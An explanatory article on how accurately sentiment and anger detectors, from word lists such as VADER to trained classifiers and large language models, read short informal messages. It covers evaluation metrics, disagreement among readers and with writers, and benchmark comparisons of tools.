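# Reliability of sentiment and anger detection in short informal text

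## How software reads emotion in a short message

Sentiment analysis sorts text as positive, negative or neutral, and the related task of emotion detection sorts it by named emotions such as anger, joy or fear. Companies run both on reviews, tweets and support requests, usually to learn what customers think or to find the people who need an answer soonest. Researchers run them on social media posts to follow public mood or look for signs of depression. Most users take a ready-made tool, a classifier they don't retrain on their own text, and it returns a label or a score for each message.

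Tools that detect emotion in text work in one of three ways: looking words up in a list, applying patterns learned from labelled examples, or asking a large language model. An invented message to a help desk can show how they differ: "great, it deleted my files again". Most people would read it as an annoyed complaint.

### Word lists

A word list, or lexicon, gives each word a fixed emotional value, and the tool scores a message by looking up the words in it. VADER, a free program from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a useful example because anyone can inspect how it works. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) started with about 9,000 words, emoticons, acronyms and slang terms. Ten people rated each one out of context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert dropped every item that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed widely, which left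 just over 7,500. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1, "horrible" −2.5 and "sux" −1.5.

Adding up values would miss a good deal of how people write, so VADER also has rules. Hutto and Gilbert found them by going through 800 tweets by hand. They then measured the strength of several by writing variants of 30 tweets (with and without capitals, say) and asking 30 people to rate the results. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the version in a popular Python toolkit, give the exact numbers:

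- A listed word in capitals moves 0.733 further from zero, but only if some other word in the message is not in capitals.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, adds 0.292 to the strength of the total, in whichever direction the total already points.
- "Very", "extremely" and similar words add 0.293 to the strength of the word they precede. "Slightly" and "barely" take the same amount away.
- A negation among the three words before a listed word multiplies its value by −0.74, so "not great" comes to −2.29, milder than a full reversal.
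- "But" halves the values that come before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.

The program adds up the adjusted values and converts the total S to a score between −1 and +1 with the formula S / √(S² + 15). In Hutto and Gilbert's example, "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", the program weakens "great" to 1.55 and strengthens "horrible" to −3.75, which gives a total of −2.2 and a final score of about −0.49.

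Suppose that "great" is the only word on the list in "Great, it deleted my files again". The total is then 3.1 and the score is 3.1 / √(9.61 + 15), or +0.62. Hutto and Gilbert count any score of +0.05 or higher as positive, so the complaint is classified as positive. The rules for emphasis make the error larger. If the same customer types "GREAT, it deleted my files again!!!", the score rises to +0.77. The rules work as their designers intended, but they amplify a value that was wrong for this sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* that these models generally hold a word's value fixed, regardless of the context or the speaker's dialect or culture.

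Even a correct score needs a cut-off before it becomes a label, and VADER's own literature gives two different ones. The 2014 paper puts the neutral band between −0.05 and +0.05, while the package documentation, in vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, gives −0.5 and +0.5 as the typical values. vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* shows a score of 0.44 for "The book was good.", which is positive under the paper's cut-off and neutral under the documentation's. Two people who both report using VADER may therefore have sorted the same messages differently.

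### Trained classifiers

To build a trained classifier, developers collect messages, have people label them, and fit a model that links features of the text to the labels, rather than setting values by hand. The oldest simple version, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears under each label and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example in which a model learns from five film reviews, three negative and two positive, and then classifies a new one, "predictable with no fun". The model drops "with" because it never occurs in the five reviews. "Predictable" and "no" occur only in negative reviews, and "fun" only in a positive one. After a small correction that keeps unseen combinations of word and label from counting as impossible, the negative label comes out nearly twice as probable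 as the positive one. The model ignores word order, so it would give the same answer if the words were shuffled.

For the deleted files, everything depends on which messages the developers used. Imagine a training set of support requests, half positive and half negative, in which "great" is four times as common in positive messages, "deleted" six times as common in negative ones, and "again" twice as common in negative ones, with the other words evenly spread. The odds are then 12 to 4 for negative, which is the right answer with a probability of 75%. Now imagine film reviews instead. "Deleted" may never occur there, in which case the model ignores it, and "again" may well lean positive, because people write that they would happily see a film again. With the same algorithm and the same message, the answer flips. (The figures are made up, but the mechanism is the real one.)

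Most current trained classifiers build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on its close relative RoBERTa. Both models are trained on a very large amount of ordinary text before any training on sentiment labels. They turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on all the other words in the message, so "great" beside "deleted my files" gets different numbers from "great" beside "service, thanks". To adapt BERT for classification, developers add a small output layer, train it from scratch on labelled messages, and let the same training slightly adjust all of BERT's parameters, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning BERT for Sequence-Level and Token-Level Applications* describes.

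A classifier trained on labelled messages can learn that "great" followed by a mishap is a complaint, if its training data contains enough similar complaints. It can only return the labels it was trained on, so one trained on positive, negative and neutral labels cannot label a message as angry.

### Large language models

A large language model produces text by repeatedly calculating how probable each possible next word is. A user can classify a message with these probabilities by supplying the text *The sentiment of the sentence "great, it deleted my files again" is:* and comparing the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative". In practice people now write an ordinary instruction, such as "Is this customer angry? Answer yes or no", and take the reply as the label.

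This method doesn't require collecting labelled messages. The model relies on what it learned from its training text, which includes many complaints that begin with a sarcastic "great" and ample evidence that people dislike losing files. A capable model will very probably answer "negative" here.

The label can depend on how the instruction is worded, because "Is the sentiment negative?" and "Is this customer angry?" are different questions that can get different answers for the same message. Many systems also pick the next word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so a borderline message may receive different labels on different runs. Unlike VADER, the method lets the user include the earlier conversation in the instruction.

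### Why a short message is hard

Hutto and Gilbert attribute part of the difficulty of analysing tweets to their shortness, which leaves little context, and part to the abbreviated way people write them. A 300-word restaurant review may contain fifteen words that carry an opinion, so a tool can get three of them wrong and still classify the review correctly from the other twelve. The message about the files contains only one obviously emotional word, and that word is misleading. With so few words, there is also a fair chance that a tool recognises none of them. When Hutto and Gilbert ran four older word lists on tweets, many tweets that expressed a feeling were classified as neutral, presumably because the lists lacked the slang, emoticons and acronyms that conveyed it.

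Better vocabulary would not fix every error, because some of the information is not in the message. A speaker's tone would leave little doubt about the meaning of "great, it deleted my files again", but in writing, capitals, punctuation and emoticons only partly replace tone. Earlier turns are missing too. If a colleague has just asked whether the nightly clean-up emptied the temporary folder, the same words are good news. "Again" refers to something that both people remember but that is not in the software's input.

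So there is a limit to how accurate any algorithm can be. Given only the six words, the best any tool can do is choose the more common reading, and it will be wrong whenever the writer meant the other one. A human stranger has the same limit. When the whole message is "ok" or "fine.", neither reading is much more likely than the other.

### Negative is not the same as angry

Sentiment tools are often used to detect anger, but a message can be negative without being angry. The writer of "I think I've lost all my photos and I don't know what to do" is frightened or sad. One family of emotion theories, summarised by Jurafsky and Martin, places every feeling in a space whose main dimensions are valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how much energy it involves). Sentiment is in effect valence alone. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, so a sentiment score cannot separate them.

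Emotion word lists are designed to record negative sentiment and anger separately. Mohammad (2026) describes the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which dates from 2010 and has about 14,200 entries. Each entry is marked yes or no for positive, for negative and for each of eight emotions, including anger. In the rows that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "worry" is marked for negative, fear, sadness and anticipation, and "garbage" for negative and disgust, but neither is marked for anger.

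The separation does not make an emotion list safe to use on its own. A companion list rates words by how strongly they are associated with anger, and "coup" scores 0.578 out of 1. A calm sentence reporting a coup would therefore register some anger that its writer never expressed.

### Counting the errors

To measure a tool's accuracy, someone must first decide which messages are angry. Usually other people read each message and assign it an emotion, called a reader label. Much more rarely, researchers ask the author what emotion the message expressed, and the answer is called a writer label. Hutto and Gilbert used reader labels, averaging 20 people's ratings of each tweet.

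Suppose readers check 1,000 support messages and find 50 angry ones. The base rate of anger, meaning the share of messages that are angry, is 5%. A hypothetical tool then sorts the same messages.

| | Readers: angry | Readers: not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: angry | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Tool: not angry | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the tool sorted correctly, 40 + 890 out of 1,000, or 93%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were truly angry, 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of truly angry messages that the tool flagged, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of messages without anger that the tool flagged, 60 out of 950, or about 6%. This rate is low even though precision is poor because the 60 mistakes are a small share of the 950 messages without anger but more than half of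 the 100 flagged messages.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.53. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the harmonic mean is used because it is conservative, staying closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average would. F1 for the "not angry" category, calculated the same way, is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, here 0.75, and it gives the 50 angry messages as much weight as the 950 others.

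A tool that never labels a message "angry" would be right about all 950 calm messages and wrong about all 50 angry ones.

| | Tool from the table above | Tool that never says "angry" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 95% |
| Recall for anger | 80% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 0% |
| F1 for anger | 0.53 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0 |

A tool that detects nothing can still be highly accurate if the messages it looks for are rare. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a pie company searches a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that answers "not about pie" every time is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them. A vendor's accuracy figure for anger detection therefore means very little unless the reader knows how many of the test messages were angry.

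Kappa, in the last row, corrects for chance agreement. In the first table, the tool labels 10% of messages "angry" and the readers label 5%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 86% of messages. Actual agreement is 93%. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement, (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

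Some tools also report a confidence score. A tool is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the messages it calls angry with 80% confidence are angry. VADER's +0.62 for the message about the deleted files measures how strongly positive the words are, so it does not mean there is a 62% chance that the customer is pleased.

Kappa is more commonly used to compare two human readers. If a second reader replaces the tool in the first table, the same calculation measures how far the two people agree about who is angry.

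## Human judgements: agreement among readers and with the writer

Tools are nearly always scored against labels assigned by readers, so how much an accuracy figure means depends on whether those readers agree with each other and, for many uses, with the person who wrote the message.

### How readers labelled GoEmotions

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, collected reader labels for 58,009 English comments from the discussion site Reddit, and developers have since trained many emotion classifiers on them. The comments contain between 3 and 30 words and punctuation marks, with a median of 12. Three raters read each comment and ticked every emotion, from a list of 27, that they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. If they weren't certain of any, they chose "neutral". They saw only the text, not its author or forum. When the three had no label in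 common, two more people rated the comment.

At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, though some of those comments needed five raters to produce a matching pair. Three or more raters shared a label on only 31%. To calculate kappa, Demszky and colleagues drew two ratings at random for each comment and compared them emotion by emotion. They also trained a BERT classifier on most of the comments and tested it on the rest.

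| Emotion | Kappa between two raters | F1 of the BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Amusement | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Fear | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Sadness | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Anger | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Annoyance | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Disappointment | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Grief | 0.10 | 0 |

The classifier does well roughly where the raters agree, partly because both depend on obvious words, such as "thanks" in a grateful comment. Frequency matters too, since grief is 30 times rarer than admiration in this collection and the classifier had few examples of it to learn from. The figures also somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. Before training and testing it, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen, and with them the 7% of comments that then had no label left. A tool would be most likely to fail on those comments.

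Some of the disagreement about anger is only about degree. The instructions defined annoyance as mild anger or irritation, and the same swear word is among the five most typical words of both categories. The classifier's F1 was 0.57 for a merged category of anger, annoyance and disapproval, and 0.70 for all negative emotions together. These labels are therefore considerably better for detecting negative emotion than for detecting anger.

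All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, while the comments came from across Reddit. Demszky and colleagues cite earlier research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions in largely the same way, but they still list the raters' shared background as a possible source of bias in the data.

*Emo Pillars* (2025), a project that trains emotion classifiers to take context into account, lists low agreement among the collection's drawbacks. It also cites Yang and colleagues (2023), who found that more labels fit these comments when the context is missing. Many of the "wrong" labels may therefore be one defensible reading among several. Yet if the recorded label is "anger" and a tool answers "annoyance", scoring rules count both a missed angry comment and a false alarm for annoyance, even though a reasonable person could have given the same answer.

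### Why disagreement limits the score

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, 910 are plainly free of anger, and for each of the other 90, one reader in three would say the writer is angry. Each reader then marks about 30 comments as angry, and any two readers have about 10 of those in common. Kappa is 0.31, the same as for anger in GoEmotions.

Even the best possible tool, one that identifies exactly which 90 comments are arguable, will lose accuracy when scored against one of these readers. It can't predict which 30 of the 90 that reader picked, because nothing in the text reveals that.

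| Who is scored against the reader | Flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal tool, flags all 90 | 90 | 30 | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Ideal tool, flags half of the 90 | 45 | 15 | 33% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Second human reader | 30 | 10 | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |

No tool can do better than 0.50 in this example, however much data or computing power its developers use. The tool does better than the second human, but two out of three of its flags are still wrong. A report that a model has outperformed people at reading emotions therefore does not mean that most of its flags are right.

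The example is pessimistic because it assumes that all disagreement comes from differences of opinion. Some of it comes from inattention. If a comment is plainly furious and one rater in five was skimming, a majority vote corrects the error and the ceiling rises. Kappa doesn't distinguish between the two causes, so the figure of 0.31 isn't enough to work out the exact ceiling for GoEmotions. The classifier's 0.47 for anger looks less poor beside the example's 0.50, but the comparison is loose because Demszky and colleagues scored the classifier against labels that at least two raters shared.

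Another way around the limit is for a tool to predict what share of readers would call a message angry. A prediction of one third would be exactly right for each of the 90 comments. Estimating these shares requires more than three readers per message, which costs money, and most collections record a yes or no for each message instead.

Agreement can also be higher than in GoEmotions. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, recruited 179 people, mostly Flemish and in their early twenties, to play customers with a problem with, for example, a flight or an online order. They chatted in Dutch with what looked like a chatbot, but a person wrote the replies and steered each chat towards a good, neutral or bad ending. The customers' messages averaged about 12 words and punctuation marks, as short as the Reddit comments. Three annotators, one of them the study's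 lead author, labelled 838 messages using a list of 11 labels. Their kappa was 0.55 for anger, 0.96 for gratitude and only 0.32 for annoyance. The shorter list, familiar setting and practised annotators probably all helped, but the annotators still had trouble agreeing on which messages showed annoyance.

### Asking the author

Readers could all agree and still be wrong about the writer's emotions. To find out how often that happens, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance by gender (men and women), age (three groups between 18 and 59) and race (Black, white and Asian). Each person uploaded screenshots of at least five of their own social media posts and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from the GoEmotions list of 27 emotions plus neutral. This produced 729 posts labelled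 by their writers.

Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three matched the post's author in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Li and colleagues also gave the screenshots, with equivalent instructions, to five language models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took a majority vote within each group and scored it against the author's labels, averaging over all the emotions.

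| Who labelled the post | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers matched to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Unmatched readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Precision is almost the same in every row. Fewer than four in ten of the emotions that people or models attributed to an author were ones the author had chosen. The models did better only in recall, and some of that advantage may come from the voting. If three readers pick three different but reasonable emotions, the majority vote produces no label. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, so they would lose fewer labels this way.

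Kappa with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, for both human readers and models. The models' F1 ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6 and the readers' from about 0.1 to 0.5. Matched readers did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. Both readers and models did badly on relief, realization and, surprisingly, neutral.

Sharing the author's age, gender and race helped a little. When Li and colleagues scored readers one at a time instead of by vote, the matched readers averaged an F1 of 0.30 and the unmatched ones 0.28, a difference that is statistically significant but hard to get excited about. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made next to no practical difference either. (None of this settles whether people who speak African American Vernacular English, or AAVE, read messages in that dialect more consistently, since the researchers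 matched people on race and not on dialect.)

Two of the researchers then read through the posts where the outsiders had done very well or very badly. The successes tended to contain words associated with the emotion, such as "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. Some of the failures had hardly any emotional wording. In one, the writer introduced a pet dove by name, added a smiley, and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Many others were Reddit comments separated from their discussion. In many cases, the writer had ticked "neutral" for a post that contained clear emotional language.

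There are several reasons not to apply the 0.40 figure to a help desk. The 28 categories make the scoring strict, since an outsider who ticks "joy" where the author ticked "excitement" scores nothing. Images appeared in 56% of the posts, so this was not purely a test of reading text. Authors labelled their posts from memory, up to a year after posting. Some author labels looked careless, but Li and colleagues kept them because nobody else can say what an author meant. The models date from 2024.

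### Shorter messages and newer models

The customer-service chats avoid three of these problems because they had no images, a label list less than half as long, and messages about as short as a real support request. After the experiment, participants labelled their own first conversation, so Labat and colleagues could compare customers with annotators message by message. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but also allows several labels per message. Alpha was 0.61 among the three annotators and averaged 0.21 between an annotator and the customer.

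For anger, the customer and the annotator both marked 23% of the messages that at least one of them called angry. If the two marked equally many messages, the annotator marked about 37 of every 100 that the customer did. The same annotators had a kappa of 0.55 for anger among themselves, so their agreement with each other was a poor guide to whether they were right about the customer.

Annoyance was even harder to detect. The messages that customers labelled as annoyed overlapped by 15% with those the annotators called annoyed and by 12% with those they called neutral. A fair share of the irritated customers evidently wrote calm messages, and no reader could be expected to detect annoyance from the text. However, the customers were participants playing a role, and some may have labelled the feeling they thought the role called for.

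For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent event that mattered to them emotionally and to label their own feelings about it, with as many labels as they liked. For 500 of the accounts, five other people guessed the writer's feelings. Measured against the writers' own labels, these readers had a macro-F1 of 0.45 on negative emotions, against 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.50 for GPT-5.2. On positive emotions the models were only slightly ahead (0.50 and 0.48, against 0.47 for the readers). When F1 was calculated for each account and then averaged, the readers scored 0.62, against 0.56 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 for Claude.

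Emotion was much easier to detect here than in a tweet. The accounts averaged about 95 words and were written to explain an emotional event, and a chatbot had helped the writers assemble them from answers to guided questions. Even so, the best models fell well short of matching the writers' own labels. Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model, also scored 0.51 on negative emotions. If a much smaller model does as well as the large ones, the remaining errors are at least as likely to come from a lack of information in the text as from a lack of ability.

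Another of the experiments supports the same conclusion. Most models' macro-F1 rose when Sun and colleagues added the writer's own explanation of how the writer had seen the event, such as who was responsible and how much control the writer had. When the models wrote this explanation themselves, their scores on negative emotions mostly fell, by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 on the per-account measure. The models tended to exaggerate the feelings and were then misled by their own wording.

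A 2026 competition used ratings instead of labels. Over several years, American service workers had answered the question "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of words, and had rated the valence (pleasantness) and arousal (energy) of the feeling themselves. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry among 25 teams, which used GPT-5 with example texts and ratings in the prompt. Its predictions correlated with the workers' own ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, where 1 is a perfect match. The organisers' simpler baseline, built on BERT, reached 0.56 and 0.30.

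That is a real improvement, but the texts were answers to a direct question about the writers' feelings. The weaker figure, for arousal, is the one that matters for anger, because arousal separates an angry person from a sad one. Much of the gain on arousal came from people whose earlier ratings the model had seen. A company scoring a stranger's message has no such ratings.

### What the text leaves out

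*Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021) suggests why outside readers, whether people or models, do not get past about this level. The researchers used posts from Vent, a social network whose users tag each post with their own emotion when they publish it. They trained a BERT-based model on millions of these posts, each no longer than 32 words and punctuation marks. They then had five people read each of 2,640 posts that the model had not seen, 30 for each of 88 emotions.

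The readers named the writer's exact emotion 11% of the time. With the 88 emotions grouped into nine broad categories, they chose the right category 34% of the time. The model did slightly better at the category level, with a micro-averaged F1 of 0.40 against the readers' 0.38. Its F1 rose to 0.47 when Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues scored it against the readers' answers instead of the writers', even though they had trained it only on the emotions writers reported for themselves.

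The lower score against writers would be expected if part of the emotion is not in the message. Readers can see the part that shows in the words, and a model can learn only that part. Vent users may also have picked some tags almost at random, which would lower the score against writers but not the score against readers.

Writers tend not to notice when their tone fails to come across. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), a set of five psychology experiments, found that people overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail. Writers "hear" a sentence in the tone they intend, which the recipient does not get, so someone being sarcastic finds it difficult to imagine the recipient taking the words at face value. Sarcasm researchers face the same problem, and some collect messages that the writers themselves marked as sarcastic. A writer's confidence that "anyone could see I was joking" is therefore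 not evidence that the text contained a tone an anger detector could have picked up.

### Which label a use needs

A tool can be good at predicting how readers will interpret a message but poor at detecting what the writer felt, or the reverse. Many uses need only the readers' interpretation. A program that warns people before they send a message that may come across as hostile should predict the recipient's reaction, whatever the sender feels. Moderating a public forum is similar, because the harm lies largely in how other people take a post. Li and colleagues make this point about toxicity and hate speech, for which they consider outsiders' labels appropriate. For these purposes, a large, varied group of readers is the right standard, and low agreement among them is useful because it identifies the messages that will divide an audience.

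Other uses, such as screening for depression, offering emotional support through a chatbot or checking whether staff are unhappy, depend on what the writer feels. Nearly all the accuracy figures that vendors could quote for these uses come from reader labels, so they measure agreement with readers instead. The customer-service study gives an idea of how much readers' and writers' answers can differ for the same messages. Researchers who follow the mood of a whole population also want to know what writers feel, but they may be able to tolerate more errors if the errors cancel out, which only a comparison with surveys can show.

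Even labels supplied by the writers themselves don't always measure what they felt. Li and colleagues asked writers what a post expressed, while the service workers in the 2026 competition rated how they felt at the time. A furious customer can write a polite refund request, which would count as angry only under the second definition. A company trying to keep that customer would need the second kind of label.

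A complaint about an angry e-mail raises the same difficulty with more at stake. A panel of readers can decide whether the e-mail broke a rule against writing messages that colleagues find aggressive. But readers can only guess whether the employee was in a rage or meant to intimidate, and the output of any tool trained on their judgements is also a guess.

A support department that wants to answer its angriest customers first can check whether its tool's scores match how customers felt by asking a few hundred of them right after the chat. Labat and colleagues did much the same with their volunteers.

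## Benchmarks of word lists and trained classifiers

Researchers have tested ready-made tools on the same labelled messages since at least 2014, and others have pooled the results of many separate tests. Nearly all of this work compares the tools' sentiment ratings with readers' labels, so it doesn't establish how well the tools detect anger. It also predates the large language models of 2025 and 2026.

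### Average accuracy across many studies

Hartmann, Heitmann and colleagues (2023), in *More than a Feeling*, combined 272 datasets containing 12 million labelled texts. Classifiers built on a pretrained language model such as BERT were over 20 percentage points more accurate than widely used word lists. Word lists do let a user look up why a message got its score. But ease of use is no longer much of a reason to prefer them, because Hartmann and colleagues released SiEBERT, a trained classifier that is as simple to run.

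The same classifiers could also do worse than expected from popular leaderboards, which rank models on a few fixed test sets. Developers compete on those sets for years and their methods probably come to suit them, so a top score is closer to a best case than to a forecast of performance on other text.

Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, covered only trained classifiers applied to Twitter. They searched for studies published in 2022, found 411 records and kept 20, excluding 16 because the journals appeared predatory. The 20 studies reported 195 accuracy figures, with an average of 80% (95% confidence interval 76% to 84%). This is close to the 78% that Hartmann and colleagues found for machine learning methods in general.

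That interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and single results vary far more. If accuracy follows the distribution that Rohde and colleagues' model assumes, the variances they report imply that about 95% of trials would have accuracies between roughly 50% and 98%. About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% between trials within the same study, so the data and set-up a team used mattered more than the algorithm it tried on them.

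### What moves an accuracy figure

The number of categories is one influence. A tool that guesses at random gets half of the messages right with two equally common categories and a third with three. Rohde and colleagues' best-fitting model, converted back to ordinary percentages, puts an older algorithm such as naive Bayes at about 87% on English tweets with two categories and about 75% with more. Neural networks come out at about 94% and 85%. (The effect of the number of categories is no longer statistically significant when all twelve study features are in the model, but 20 studies are few for twelve features.)

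Accuracy also depends on class balance, meaning how evenly the messages are spread over the categories. One commonly used test set of 3,771 random tweets is 67% neutral. VADER classifies 60% of them correctly, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be more accurate. Per-category precision and recall would show that such a program never detects the other categories, but 77% of the trials that Rohde and colleagues collected did not report these measures.

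Hartmann and colleagues say that text length and the number of categories are the most important things to consider when estimating a method's accuracy. Average accuracy on tweets is therefore likely to be too high an estimate for a four-word chat message.

Labels produced by automatic tools can also inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. In *Investigating the Lack of Consensus among Sentiment Analysis Tools*, Palomino, Varma and colleagues labelled tweets about American football by running three ready-made tools and keeping the 86,278 tweets on which at least two agreed. A classifier trained on three quarters of these tweets was 90% accurate on the rest. No person had checked the labels, so the 90% measures how well the classifier copies the tools. Rohde and colleagues suspect that something similar raised the scores in studies that used a word list to label their data, although the difference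 they measured could be due to chance.

It is unwise to expect 80% in a new setting. Most of the 20 studies were about COVID-19. They also typically trained a classifier on some of their tweets and tested it on others from the same collection. A ready-made tool does not have that advantage when a company first uses it on its support inbox.

### Many tools on the same messages

Testing every tool on every dataset separates differences between tools from differences between datasets, which pooled averages mix together. Abbasi, Hassan and Dhar (2014), in *Benchmarking Twitter Sentiment Analysis Tools*, ran 20 commercial and free tools on five sets of tweets and analysed the errors to identify the most common difficulties. Some tools first needed extensive tuning on labelled data, and the paper reports their results separately.

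*SentiBench* (Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues, 2016) left out most tools that need tuning on labelled data, because few users have such data. It ran 24 methods, most of them based on word lists, as supplied on 18 labelled datasets of tweets, comments and reviews. Where developers had published only a list of words, Ribeiro and colleagues combined it with VADER's rules for features such as capitals and negation. They scored the tools on three categories (positive, negative and neutral) for the 13 datasets with enough neutral messages. The macro-F1 results for four of these illustrate the spread.

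| Messages | Average words | Best tool | Umigon | Worst tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from a 2013 competition | 20 | 0.61 (Umigon) | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Random tweets | 14 | 0.67 (Umigon) | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| BBC forum comments | 64 | 0.49 (Semantria) | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| New York Times comments | 18 | 0.44 (SO-CAL) | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The tools that score worst give almost every message the same label. One is a word list whose values come from tweets containing emoticons, and it rates practically everything as positive.

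*SentiBench* compared 24 methods on 13 datasets, and six different methods ranked first on at least one dataset. Umigon, a free program designed for tweets, ranked first on five of the Twitter datasets but eighteenth on the New York Times comments. VADER had the best average rank without coming first on any dataset, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't test the tools beforehand. Even the best method was not very accurate on seven of the datasets, where its macro-F1 was below 0.54.

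The BBC comments also show that longer text is not always easier to classify. They are more than four times as long as the random tweets, yet every good tool did worse on them. A long, angry comment about politics can contain many pleasant words, and VADER labelled many of the negative comments positive. People had labelled only 99 of the 1,000 comments positive, so these errors left just 16% of VADER's positive labels correct.

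Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that tools tend to do better on the data their own developers used to validate them. With neutral messages left out, VADER scored a macro-F1 of 0.99 on the 4,200 tweets collected by its developers, Hutto and Gilbert. It scored 0.84 on another set of tweets, 0.67 on comments from the news site Digg, and 0.55 on the BBC comments. The 15-point drop between the two sets of tweets is large, though the second set contains only 359 tweets. Across all the datasets, excluding a tool's own data worsened its average rank only slightly.

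### Neutral messages

Neutral is the hardest of the three categories for most tools. Some use the label too often, such as SentiStrength, a word list with additional rules, which labels a message neutral unless it detects clear evidence of feeling. Others almost never use it.

Published accuracy figures depend on how researchers score a tool. They can have it sort every message as positive, negative or neutral, or they can remove the neutral messages and count only those the tool labeled positive or negative. On the BBC comments, SentiStrength is 44% accurate by the three-category method and 94% accurate by the two-category method. In the two-category test, it gave a positive or negative label to only 33% of the comments that deserved one, and the 94% applies to those. Ribeiro and colleagues call this share coverage and report it next to accuracy, but a vendor might not.

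A company searching for complaints needs to know how many negative messages a tool finds and how many others it flags by mistake. People labelled about 138 of every 1,000 tweets in the 2013 competition as negative. The flag counts below follow from the precision and recall that Ribeiro and colleagues report.

| Tool | Flagged as negative per 1,000 tweets | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiStrength | 67 | 48% | 23% |
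| Sentiment140 | 102 | 51% | 38% |
| VADER | 183 | 44% | 59% |
| Umigon | 194 | 40% | 56% |
| Stanford's neural network | 835 | 15% | 91% |

Stanford's network flags five in six tweets as negative, so it finds nearly all the negative ones, but its precision is barely above the 14% that random flagging would give. Its developers trained it on sentences from film reviews, where flat statements of fact are presumably rarer than on Twitter. SentiStrength has higher precision but misses three quarters of the negative tweets. None of the five tools has a precision clearly above 50%.

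The labels may be partly at fault. Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled 1% of the messages in each dataset, and their agreement with the original labels (kappa) ranged from 0.40 to 1.00. Most of the disagreements involved neutral messages. These samples are too small to settle much. For example, the kappa of 1.00 came from a set of 359 tweets, of which they would have checked about four. But people evidently also disagree about where neutral ends and mildly negative begins.

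### Disagreement between tools

Anyone who uses a single tool assumes that the others are no better, or at least that they give similar answers. Palomino and colleagues tested the second assumption by running seven tools on 1,525,050 tweets about the Super Bowl in February 2020. Nobody labelled the tweets by hand, so the experiment measures agreement between the tools, not their accuracy.

One of the seven tools was a classifier that Palomino and colleagues had trained to copy three of the others. Among the other six, SentiStrength and VADER agreed most often, giving the same label to 71% of the tweets. Stanford's network and uClassify, a commercial service, agreed least often, on 33%, which is about the rate expected from choosing among three labels at random. SentiStrength, VADER and TextBlob, another popular tool, agreed on 52%. Sentiment140 classified 73% of the tweets as neutral, far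 more than any other tool. Its developers count a tweet as neutral if it could appear as a newspaper headline or a sentence in Wikipedia, but their original training data contained no neutral tweets. An advertiser measuring viewers' reactions would have got different results from Sentiment140 and VADER.

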